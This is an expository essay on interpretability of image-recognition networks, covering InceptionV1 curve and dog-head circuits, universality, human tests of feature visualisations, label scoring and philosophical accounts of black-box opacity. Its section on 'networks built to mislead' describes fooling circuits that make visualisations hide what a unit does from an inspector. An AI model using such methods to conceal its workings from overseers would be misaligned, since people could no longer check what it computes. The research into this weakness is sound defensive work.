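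The labels also showed that strong activations are very rare. Most of the images labelled as curves activated the unit weakly or not at all, which seems to be evidence against it being a curve detector. The researchers suggest weighting each activation by its size, since larger values have more effect on the next layer. For example, if a unit has the value 1 in 10% of cases and 20 in 1% of cases, the weak activations contribute 0.1 to its average and the strong ones 0.2. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of unit 379's output. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, but 45% is a lot to explain this way.

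Drawn curves give cleaner evidence, because researchers can vary one property at a time. The most effective drawings raised unit 379's value to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, and changing the colour made little difference. Angles activated the unit less as they became less curve-like. When the researchers rotated photographs of curves, each unit's response faded as the next unit's grew. The units are also fragile, since barely visible changes to some drawings could move a unit's value by several standard deviations.

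The ten units leave gaps in the range of orientations. Units that respond to curves in two orientations help fill them, as do additional curve detectors that Gorton (2024) found with sparse autoencoders.

### From lines to curves

InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors over five layers. Edge detectors feed into line detectors and small curve detectors, which feed into the curve detectors in mixed3b. The early curve detectors in the layer just before mixed3b also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, a fault the mixed3b detectors don't have.

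The weights between the two layers suggest why. All along the curve, early detectors with a similar orientation excite the later unit, and those with the opposite orientation inhibit it, much as in the arch example. If an early detector's orientation differs slightly from the later unit's, its positive weights are often larger on the side of the curve where the two line up better.

The pictures of the weights also rotate with the curve that the unit detects, so understanding the weights for one orientation provides most of the explanation for the others. But besides these large weights, there are many small ones whose role Olah and colleagues don't understand.

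In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their explanation of curve detectors by writing a short program that filled in the weights of hundreds of units over five layers, without copying the learned values. The reconstruction has around 50,000 parameters. When they tested the artificial and original detectors on drawn curves, the artificial units' responses approximated those of the originals across a range of radii and orientations.

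This is a much harder test than labelling a unit, because a vague or mistaken account of the weights would probably produce units that don't detect curves. But the comparison covers only the units' responses to simple drawings, not how accurately InceptionV1 would classify photographs with the artificial units in place. The artificial units also handle varied colours and textures less well, so the program leaves out part of what the learned weights do. A working reconstruction shows that the proposed method can detect curves, but not that the trained network uses only that method. The best evidence that it does is that the large learned weights have the pattern the explanation predicts.

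### Dog heads and cars

Circuits in later layers are harder to test this thoroughly. One that Olah and colleagues describe spans four layers and recognises dog heads facing either way. It has separate units for heads facing left and heads facing right, and each side inhibits the other. A later unit then responds to both. In simplified form, with l and r for the evidence of a left-facing and a right-facing head, the later unit computes

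max(0, l − r) + max(0, r − l)

This is 1 when there is evidence for one direction only, and 0 when there is equal evidence for both. The circuit shows how a network can represent viewpoint in one layer and produce a unit that is invariant to it in a later one. The weights for a head joined to a neck require the head to be on the correct side, so the circuit does not achieve invariance by the cruder method of detecting eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

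An explanation of this kind also lets researchers predict what changing the circuit will do. Olah reports that removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. Many of the MIT group's ablations can't confirm a prediction in this way, because the group chose them by the damage they did.

In a layer called mixed4c, one unit detects cars by combining windows at the top of its filter with wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the car signal spreads over several units that mainly detect other things, especially dogs, rather than going to another car detector.

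Olah and colleagues attribute this to superposition, which does little harm here because cars and dogs seldom appear together. The circuit also shows that a network's failure to separate two things isn't the only cause of polysemantic units, since this network had separated cars from dogs before mixing them.

Mixing several meanings in one unit makes the weights much harder to interpret. If a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five meanings, the same weights carry 25 possible connections between meanings, and nobody can examine them one at a time. In the car circuit, the weights into the mixed4c unit are easy to interpret, but the weights out of it are not.

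### Whether different networks learn the same circuits

Even a complete explanation of InceptionV1 would be of limited use if every network solved the same problem differently. Nothing in the arithmetic prevents this. The earlier task of telling whether a chair stands out from its background, with each brightness (c and b) equal to 0 or 1, has at least two solutions:

max(0, c − b) + max(0, b − c)

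max(0, c + b) − 2 · max(0, c + b − 1)

Both networks give 1 when the chair and background differ and 0 when they match. In the first network, one unit detects a brighter chair and the other a brighter background. In the second, one unit adds the brightness of the chair and background, and the other detects that both are white. An explanation of the first network's units and weights would therefore be wrong about the second, even though their outputs are always the same. Universality is thus a claim about what training tends to produce.

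Olah and colleagues call their evidence that different networks learn similar features "anecdotal". They found curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a version of ResNet-50. In the same four networks, they also found a less familiar family of units that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. These units probably help to find the edges of objects in front of a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), which studies this family, notes that biologists had already found curve detectors in the visual cortex of animals.

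The cleanest comparison is between networks that differ only in their random starting weights. Olah and colleagues saw some low-level features form repeatedly in ordinary CNNs trained from scratch on ImageNet. The MIT group's five AlexNets offer indirect evidence about later layers, since the link between a unit's concepts and the class most harmed by removing that unit partly carried over between training runs. This doesn't show that the runs produced the same weights, or even units that correspond one to one.

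Finding correlated units in two networks wouldn't be enough evidence either, because a unit that detects fur and one that detects dogs' bodies would often be active in the same photographs, though they compute different things. The examples above fall well short of the higher standard set by Olah and colleagues, which is to find the same features across several layers of several networks and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them.

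Newer evidence supports universality for curves, at least as a claim about features. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features in vision transformers. In the second layer of one transformer, they found curve detectors that together cover the full range of angles. This is the same kind of family found in convolutional networks, despite the very different design. But a transformer has no convolutional filters between its layers, so it can't have the same circuit, meaning the same grids of weights.

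Olah also mentions possible exceptions, such as some networks trained to play Atari video games, which seem largely not to learn features that people can recognise.

Researchers disagree about how much depends on universality. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review mainly about transformers, treat it as a fundamental premise and argue that attempts to understand large language models would be practically doomed without it. Olah and colleagues think research on circuits could continue if universality turned out to be false, but would have to concentrate on a few important networks. Their view seems more reasonable, since an explanation of one network's weights can be true even if another network has different weights.

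### How much has been explained

In 2020, Olah's group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units "quite well", including about 80% of those in the early layers. But understanding a unit is easier than understanding its weights. The hand-written curve circuit has around 50,000 parameters and InceptionV1 has roughly seven million, so the reconstruction would cover less than 1% of the network even if it had explained every learned weight it replaced. In the same talk, Olah said that "no human being understands any non-trivial neural network".

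The published circuits are also favourable examples. *Zoom In* chose them as illustrations, and the most thoroughly tested one is in the early layers, where researchers can easily generate test pictures and trace every connection back to the pixels. Cammarata and colleagues argue that the basic function of a family of units is usually clear at a glance, and that months of work add detail. But explaining the weights requires that detail.

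Some researchers now use programs to find circuits, for example by pruning, which deletes connections while trying to preserve a network's ability to recognise a chosen category. Andrade (2025) obtained circuits with an average sparsity of 45.3% (normally the share of connections removed). These circuits kept an average of 90.9% of the original network's score on a measure of how well a circuit can replace the full network for its category. In *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, a median of 5% of the connections was enough to keep 85% of the original score. Some pairs of category circuits shared less than 1% of their circuitry, and others more than 99%.

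These numbers show that recognising one category may need only a small part of a network, but not that this part works as it did before pruning. In the second study, scores often rose with pruning, reaching a median peak of 188% of the original with 13.3% of the connections left, so the circuits that outscored the full network can't have been behaving exactly like it. The researchers suspect that the full network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways, which a pruned circuit may no longer need to do. Pruning can also create a working classifier from a network with random weights, so a circuit's success doesn't prove that training produced it.

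Kim, Kim and colleagues build circuits from sparse autoencoder features instead. For a given class, their program selects the features with the greatest estimated effect on the class score, then works backwards one layer at a time, selecting the features with the greatest effect on those already chosen. To test a circuit C, they calculate its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

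Here m is the score for the class minus the average score over all classes, G is the full model, and ∅ is the empty circuit. If m is 10 for the full model, 2 for the empty circuit and 8 for the chosen circuit, faithfulness is (8 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 75%. The table gives results for a vision transformer trained with labels, summarised over circuits of different sizes.

| Circuit made of | Faithfulness, random choice | Faithfulness, best method |
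|---|---|---|
| Single units | 24.9% | 61.4% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 30.2% | 94.1% |

The gap between the two rows is good evidence that the choice of features matters for finding compact circuits. A separate test was less impressive, because when Kim, Kim and colleagues removed a circuit's features from one layer, activations of its features in later layers fell by only 54.5% on average, compared with 35.6% for random circuits. Much of the later features' activity therefore came from outside the circuit.

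The method is also simple because it leaves out much of what is needed to explain the model in terms of its parameters. It averages each feature over all positions in the image, bypasses the details of attention, and connects features by estimated effects rather than learned weights. The resulting circuit can show that one feature influenced another when the model classified a particular photograph, but not how the model's parameters produced that influence.

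## Whether people can tell what a unit responds to

The argument for answering the complaint with labelled units also needs people to understand what the units respond to. Researchers who have spent months on one network may be poor judges of this, so several groups have run experiments with participants. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for interpreting AI models, measures how useful an explanation is by how much it improves people's predictions:

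utility = P(correct with the explanation) − P(correct without it)

If people predict a unit's behaviour correctly 50% of the time without help and 80% of the time after seeing some pictures, the pictures have a utility of 0.3.

### Synthesising a picture for one unit

The pictures can be photographs that activate the unit strongly, or synthetic ones made by activation maximisation, also known as feature visualisation. Starting from random noise, the program repeatedly adjusts every pixel along the gradient of the unit's value:

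x ← x + η · ∂a(x)/∂x

Here x is the picture, a(x) is the unit's average value over its activation map, and η sets the size of the step. This is the reverse of training, where the pictures stay fixed and the weights change.

At a single position with pixels p and q, the edge-detecting filter with weights 1 and −1 has the value max(0, p − q) after ReLU. When p is larger than q, the gradient is 1 for p and −1 for q. Steps of 0.1 along the gradient change the pixels from 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.4, then to 0.8 and 0.3, until they reach their limits of 1 and 0. The result is a white pixel to the left of a black one, which is the edge the filter detects.

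For units in later layers, this simple procedure gives noisy pictures, so researchers shift and rotate the picture at random between steps. When they make several pictures for one unit, they also add a term that rewards variety. These additions make the pictures easier to look at, but the results then depend partly on the researchers' choices.

Synthetic pictures are appealing because they should contain only what raises a unit's value, whereas photographs mix features. For example, photographs that activate a feather detector would mostly show birds, so a viewer couldn't tell whether the unit responds to feathers, beaks or blue sky.

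### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether pictures help people tell what a unit responds to. Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activate a unit of InceptionV1 and nine that produce very low activation. They then saw two new photographs, one from the top of the unit's range and one from the bottom, and chose which activates it more strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

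The first experiment had ten participants, all familiar with CNNs, and 45 units. The second had 23 participants, ten of them experts, and 80 units. It also included a condition that showed only one strongly activating picture.

| Pictures that participants saw | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, first experiment | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, second experiment | 72% | 91% |
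| One strongest, second experiment | 65% | 73% |

Participants in the first experiment were close to chance without any reference pictures, so both kinds of picture help. Photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, helped more, and in that experiment people also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with them. Experts did no better than other participants. It also made little difference whether the researchers had picked units that looked easy to interpret or chosen them at random, which partly answers the worry that published visualisations are unusually clear examples.

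The test pictures are photographs, which may give photographs an unfair advantage as explanations. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose of an explanation is to show how units behave on natural images, and that seems right. But someone who has seen nine birds can pick out a tenth without knowing whether feathers, beaks or sky activate the unit. The researchers were often surprised by correct choices and couldn't say how the participants had made them.

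*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, 2021) used a task that is harder to solve by matching whole pictures. Participants had to predict how covering part of a photograph, such as a dog's head, would change a unit's value. Synthetic pictures raised their accuracy only from 60% to 68%, and had no substantial advantage over simpler visualisations. People can therefore be good at predicting which photographs activate a unit and still have a poor idea of what in the photograph is responsible.

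### Older and newer networks

Larger networks might have units that are easier to understand. If superposition comes from having too few units, a network with more of them could give each feature its own. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this with the two-photograph task. They compared nine networks, ranging in size from GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to a ConvNeXt (89 million). Two were vision transformers, and two had been trained by the CLIP method to match 400 million pictures with their captions.

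More than 1,900 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk gave over 130,000 answers about 767 randomly chosen units. About 76,000 answers passed the attention checks, leaving answers from about 30 people for each unit. When the reference pictures were photographs, people were right around 80% of the time for all nine networks, and most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. None did better than GoogLeNet, the oldest, and the ConvNeXt and the vision transformers did worse. Synthetic pictures helped less than photographs for every network tested with them.

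Network Dissection found more unique detectors in a large ResNet than in GoogLeNet, which seems to conflict with this result. But its count favours wide layers, while the human test measures how well people do on an average unit. The ConvNeXt's low score fits Godfrey and colleagues' finding that, at one point in such a network, single units match concepts no better than random mixtures of units do.

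Colin and Goetschalckx (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, reached a similar conclusion about newer models. They asked people to predict where in a new picture a feature would be active, and to describe what the feature represents. They analysed 13,400 answers from 377 participants about six vision transformers. The four foundation models, which learn from very large collections of data for use in many tasks, were consistently less interpretable than supervised models of the same size. Interpretability didn't correlate with performance on any benchmark they examined. These results make it less likely that vision models will become understandable as they improve unless people aim for that, though the study didn't cover CNNs.

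Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing people on all of GoogLeNet's units, about 7,000 by their count, would take more than 200,000 answers and cost around $25,000. They published their data to help others build automated tests. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposes an automated test called "in-silico psychophysics", a computer version of the human experiment.

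A simple automated test would measure how similar each new photograph is to the reference pictures and choose the closer one. It would be useful only if its choices agreed with people's, which simple methods may not achieve. Zimmermann and colleagues looked at whether people find a unit easier to understand when its activity is concentrated in one part of the activation map, or when few photographs activate it. Neither property reliably predicted the human scores.

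### Beyond the strongest responses

The 80% score comes from photographs at the very ends of each unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two ResNet-50s, one of them trained by the CLIP method, with less extreme photographs. These were around the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's values, paired with equally moderate ones from the other end. The reference pictures were still extreme.

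Accuracy dropped sharply at the first step, from the most extreme photographs to those at the 99th percentile, even though these still activate the unit more strongly than 99 out of 100 photographs do. With synthetic reference pictures, accuracy fell nearly to chance at this step. Units that people had found easy in the original test didn't necessarily stay easy.

Part of the drop may reflect how rare each kind of object is in ImageNet, where each of the 1,000 classes makes up about 0.1% of the pictures. Suppose a unit responds most strongly to five breeds of dog. Photographs of these breeds could fill the top 0.5% of its responses, so a photograph at the 99th percentile would show something else. A person who had correctly worked out that the unit detects dogs would then have to guess.

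The researchers argue that the harder test is fair, because the values of the 15 units they plotted form a single peak that tapers off smoothly. They take this as a sign that moderate and strong responses reflect the same kind of behaviour. But different features could cause different parts of a smooth distribution. In Zhou and colleagues' work, for example, a unit that matched horses at a strict threshold matched "brown" at a looser one.

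How much the moderate responses matter depends on what the next layer does with them. If a unit is above zero for only a tenth of photographs, ReLU sets its value at the 85th percentile to zero, so failing to predict that value matters little. Its value at the 99th percentile does reach the next layer, so a label that covers only the top 0.5% of responses leaves out some of what the unit contributes to the network's predictions. The work on curve detectors, which took months and included photographs from the whole range of activation, better shows what understanding a unit would require.

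### Networks built to mislead

A synthetic picture can also be entirely wrong about how a unit treats photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, demonstrated this by adding a "fooling circuit" to InceptionV1. Suppose that unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. The researchers trained a further unit, E, to output 1 for photographs and 0 for the pictures that arise during feature visualisation. They then connected the three so that a new unit, A, behaves like F on photographs and like D during visualisation. In simplified form:

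B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

The constant k is large enough to push either B or C below zero before ReLU. With k = 100 and made-up values for D and F, the circuit gives:

| Input | D | F | E | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of feathers | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Photograph of a doughnut | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Synthetic feathers | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
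| Synthetic doughnut | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Because visualisation starts from noise, E is 0 from the beginning, and the only way to raise A is to draw a doughnut. By copying the circuit for every unit in the last layer, the researchers could swap the units' visualisations or make them show the Mona Lisa. InceptionV1's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

A second method doesn't need a unit like E. Synthetic pictures usually push a unit's value far above any that photographs produce. The researchers added filters with biases so negative that they output zero for photographs but dominate at these extreme values. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

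These networks show that a visualisation alone cannot establish what a unit does with photographs. A company could therefore alter a model to hide something from an inspector who relied on visualisations. Nobody expects ordinary training to produce a fooling circuit, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined unaltered networks. If the synthetic picture for a cat unit shows what the unit responds to in photographs of cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as those photographs do. They found that the network processes the synthetic picture and the photographs largely along different paths.

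They conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images, which seems somewhat too strong. A picture that isolates a few features should activate different units from a photograph full of other things, and Borowski's participants did learn something from the synthetic pictures. The researchers also prove that visualisations are guaranteed to be reliable only for a very small set of functions, so one would need to know a lot about a network already to trust them. But a particular visualisation can be right without a guarantee, and the researchers themselves say the method remains useful.

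These attacks don't undermine other evidence about units. Photographs that strongly activate unit A would still show feathers, and anyone who read its weights would find the connection to E. The case for curve detectors uses photographs, drawings and weights as well as synthetic pictures, so it doesn't depend on the visualisations being reliable.

### How to score a written label

A written label such as "pets" gives a more definite prediction of what a unit responds to than a set of pictures does, but researchers disagree about how to score such labels. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that 18 scores, taken from earlier work and standard statistics, can all be calculated from the unit's value for each picture or other input and whether the label fits that input.

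In their example, six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit is active for the dogs and the cat. The correct label is "pet". The table compares it with three other labels.

| Label | Share of activating pictures that fit the label | Share of fitting pictures that activate the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
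| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "pet" and "animal" the same score, and precision gives "pet", "dog" and "cat" the same score. Only IoU gives the correct label, "pet", a higher score than all the others.

They turned this into two sanity checks. The missing-labels test removes a correct label from a random half of the pictures it fits, which makes the label too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles the number of pictures with the label, which makes it too broad. A sensible score should fall in both cases. The next table shows how often several scores fell for real units in vision and language models.

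| Score | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUC (how often an activating picture fits the label better than another picture) | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Difference in average activation with and without the concept | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90% of units, both in these experiments and in simulations of ideal units. The five scores that passed were IoU, correlation, the F1 score, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve.

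The main reason for failure is that most concepts are rare. Suppose a unit is active for exactly the ten pictures of lamps in a collection of 10,000. Labeling ten other pictures "lamp" as well makes half the "lamp" labels wrong, but lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99.9%. IoU falls from 1 to 0.5, because it leaves out the thousands of pictures that are not labeled "lamp" and do not activate the unit.

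These results support Network Dissection's use of IoU, though not its low cut-off. They count against asking people whether a label fits a unit's most active patches, as the MIT group did to check its labels, because that measures something close to recall. The two-photograph test has a similar weakness because it roughly measures AUC. For example, someone who thinks a dog detector responds to all animals will still choose a photograph of a dog over one of a bridge.

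A good score must pass both tests, but a poor one might too. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore also checked whether each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones for units with known meanings, such as those that give the class scores. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88, IoU 0.81 and recall 0.67. They suggest that scores like correlation do better because they use the unit's actual values, whereas IoU uses only whether each value passes a threshold. But when half the pictures came from the top of the unit's range, a common shortcut, correlation lost its advantage and failed the extra-labels test.

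### Testing labels with new pictures and interventions

Sen Sarma and colleagues tested their labels on new pictures from a Google image search. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) generate new pictures instead. Their program looks for units that respond much more strongly to some photographs than to most. It crops the most active regions, sorts them into groups and finds words to match each group. An image generator then makes pictures from the words, and the program measures the share that activates the unit more strongly than 99% of ordinary photographs do.

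For one unit in a ResNet-18, this share was 98% for "curly dense coat" but 26% for a label about small round beards, although both labels came from photographs that strongly activated the unit. The share averaged 86.3% across a ResNet-50's last layer before the class scores, compared with 57.9% for the best earlier method and 45.0% for Network Dissection.

The comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because the method discards labels that score below the initial average and then recalculates the average. If four labels scored 90%, 80%, 30% and 20%, discarding the last two would raise the average from 55% to 85% without improving any label. Without the verification step, the method averaged 72.9%, still well ahead of the others.

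The score is also a form of precision, so it can't detect a label that is too narrow. If a unit responds to pets, the label "dog" would get a perfect score because pictures of dogs would all activate the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that tests with generated pictures have this problem in general, because they show how a unit responds when the concept is present but not what else activates it.

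Researchers can also intervene inside the network. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) studied models that combine an image encoder with a language model. They gave the encoder a blank white picture, added the direction of one sparse autoencoder feature to its internal values, and prompted the language model to describe the picture. The description reflects how the feature affects the later parts of the model, rather than what the photographs that activate it most strongly have in common.

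This can avoid mistakes caused by context. For one feature, the label based on the top photographs was "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while the label from the intervention described thin, intertwined branches with berries. Among the 300 features on which the two methods differed most, highlighting the active regions of the top photographs still produced labels naming an animal instead of the background in 125 cases for one model. Covering the inactive regions reduced this number to 19.

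On most measures of quality, however, labels from the intervention alone did worse than labels from top photographs, and combining the two methods did best. Labels from photographs tended to score higher when the intervention produced a similar description, so agreement between the methods is a sign that a label is right. The intervention needs a language model that can already interpret the encoder's output, which an ordinary classifier such as AlexNet or ResNet-50 doesn't have.

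## What it means to call a network a black box

Anyone who downloads AlexNet can print all its weights, run it on a photograph and record every value its units produce. So critics who call a CNN a black box can't mean that its contents are hidden, only that people lack an explanation of what those contents do. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how a network learns, but not what it learns.

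Some models are black boxes in the more literal sense that their owners keep them secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes these proprietary models from models that are too complicated for any human to comprehend. Her example of a proprietary model is COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Its documentation suggests that people could understand the formula if the company published it. AlexNet is the opposite case, because its weights are public but people still call it a black box.

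### Knowing every step of a calculation

Philosophers of science have discussed a similar problem with computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. These are roughly the parts that matter for justifying the result. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

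AlexNet seems to qualify easily as a black box. Its first layer alone needs about 105 million multiplications for each image. A person doing one multiplication per second without a break would take more than three years to check that layer for one image.

By that standard, though, the average of 105 million numbers would be just as opaque, and nobody finds averages mysterious. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel makes a related objection to Humphreys's emphasis on speed. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer happens too fast to follow, but a person can examine it afterwards.

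Whether a computation is a black box depends on which of its elements are relevant, and Humphreys leaves room for judgement about that. One mathematician may treat a step as part of a proof's justification while another finds it too trivial to include. To understand how an average was computed, it is enough to know the formula and the data. For most of AlexNet, nobody has a short description that could replace the list of multiplications.

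Where researchers have such a description, the network is less opaque. A couple of sentences explain most of what the large weights of InceptionV1's curve detectors do. Those units are less opaque to Cammarata, who spent months on them, than to a newcomer, which fits a definition of opacity relative to a person and a time. Greif points out in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that "opacity" can refer either to a property of an AI system or to the epistemic situation of humans. The difference matters for the complaint about CNNs because research can improve what people know about a network without changing the network.

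### The algorithm, the code and the run

Creel divides transparency into three forms. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that turn its input into its output. Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data. She considers only opacity that troubles skilled people, so code doesn't count as opaque just because most of the public can't read it.

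Engineers understand a CNN's short code well, and they know its training algorithm, gradient descent. But Creel notes that a machine learning system contains at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the system learns. People can't describe the learned one. Saying that it consists of convolutions and ReLUs doesn't explain what a particular network does, because the same description fits a network that recognises chairs and one that recognises tumours. The rule "look for windows above wheels", from the car circuit in InceptionV1, is closer to what Creel has in mind.

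Programs that people write can be functionally opaque too. Creel gives the example of climate models, which accumulate kludges, local fixes that make the model work but have no theoretical basis. The curve circuit has many small weights whose role Olah and colleagues don't understand. These may be similar to kludges, or they may be doing something systematic that nobody has noticed.

Run transparency can fail even when people know the algorithm and the code. Rudin describes a network for reading chest X-rays that picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of X-ray machine, not the patient's condition. Someone who knew only that a unit responded to a certain pattern of strokes would have had to look at the X-rays to learn that the pattern was a printed word.

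### Three kinds of transparency and some hard cases

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) draws the most widely used distinctions. A model is simulatable if a person can use the input and parameters to work through every step of a prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the training procedure well enough to say, for example, that it will reach a unique solution.

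A linear model with a million weights multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A person doing one multiplication per second would need nearly twelve days to work out a prediction, so the model isn't simulatable. It can still be decomposable, because a weight of 0.3 means that raising its input by 1 raises the score by 0.3, whatever the other inputs are. In Creel's terms, the model's algorithm is completely known.

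Even so, its weights are easy to misread. If two inputs are almost always equal, weights of 5 and −4.9 give nearly the same predictions as 0.1 and 0, but make the inputs appear to have large and opposite effects. In Lipton's medical example, the association between vaccination and the risk of flu may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Lipton says linear models have a unique solution, but when there are fewer training examples than weights, many sets of weights can fit the data equally well unless the training procedure includes a rule for choosing between them.

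A decision tree makes a prediction through a series of questions, and each answer determines the next question. A tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions can contain 1,048,575 questions, but any one prediction uses only 20. Lipton therefore suggests two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and one based on the work needed for a prediction. A tree this large meets only the second. If the tree were used for diagnosis, a patient could check every step behind their own result, but no doctor could keep the whole tree in mind and say which patients it works badly for. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable models, limits the depth of its decision trees for this reason.

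Now suppose that every unit of a CNN has a correct label. The network is still not simulatable, because labels don't reduce the number of multiplications, and its training is no better understood. It is more decomposable than before, but only in part. Take two networks that both have a unit f for wolf-like faces and a unit s for snow, and that answer "wolf" when the score is above 2:

first network: score = 4f

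second network: score = f + 3s

| Photograph | f | s | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | 1 | 1 | 4, wolf | 4, wolf |
| Husky on grass | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8, husky | 0.2, husky |
| Husky in snow | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8, husky | 3.2, wolf |

Both networks have the same, correct labels, but only the second mistakes a husky in snow for a wolf. Freiesleben mentions this shortcut as one that networks may really learn. With only two units, a reader can find the fault by reading the labels together with the weights. In ResNet-50, each class score is a weighted sum of 2,048 values, so the last step alone would resemble a linear model with 2,048 named inputs, and a reader could not tell from the labels how the network computes those inputs.

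These cases show why the number of parameters doesn't determine whether a model is a black box. The linear model and the tree are about the same size, but a person can work through a prediction from only one of them. A small model that adds three inputs called V1, V2 and V3 is easy to calculate, but it isn't decomposable if nobody knows what the inputs measure. Lipton concludes that very large linear models, unwieldy lists of rules and deep trees can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

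The three-input sum is also a counterexample to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey that treats Lipton's distinctions as levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. The two-unit network for detecting contrast, described earlier, is another. On Lipton's definitions it is simulatable, because anyone can work through it by hand, but it is not algorithmically transparent, because at least two sets of weights solve the task and nothing guarantees which one training will find.

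Definitions have also changed over time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* defines algorithmic transparency as being able to fully examine the mathematical process from input to output. AlexNet meets that definition but not Lipton's. Lipton advises that any claim about interpretability should first fix a definition, and the complaint that CNNs are black boxes would be clearer if the people making it had done so. The complaint is true if it means that CNNs lack simulatability, and no amount of labelling will change that. If it means that they lack decomposability, it is partly true, and more so for some parts of a network than others.

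### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin objects to the whole approach of training an opaque model and explaining it afterwards. By an explanation she means a separate, simpler model that reproduces most of the black box's behaviour. She argues that such an explanation "must be wrong" for some inputs, because one that matched the original completely would equal it, and nobody would need the original any more. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a person given an explanation for a particular input has no way to know whether it is right.

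Even an explanation model that matches every prediction can be wrong about how the original model works, because two models can make the same predictions from different features. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history but not race. Since race is correlated with both in the data that Rudin has examined, an explanation model could imitate the predictions using race. A judge who relied on it could then wrongly conclude that the system predicts an arrest because the defendant is black. The confusion between basketballs and the colour orange also comes from correlated features.

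An explanation may also leave out too much. A saliency map marks the pixels that most affect a network's score for a class. In Rudin's example, which uses a photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. They show which pixels matter, but not why those pixels are evidence for a dog rather than a flute.

She therefore wants people to use models that are interpretable from the start for high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment. One policy she considers would forbid a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. This would have little downside if such models were common, and she argues that they are. In data from Broward County in Florida, a model with three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

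Her more general argument concerns what she calls the Rashomon set, all the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. If the set is large and its members make varied predictions, it probably contains a simple model, which is a reason to look for one but not a guarantee that one exists. Her best evidence comes from tables of meaningful facts, such as ages and numbers of arrests, and nobody has a three-rule model that recognises a ski resort from pixels. She accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there.

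### Labels and circuits as replies to Rudin

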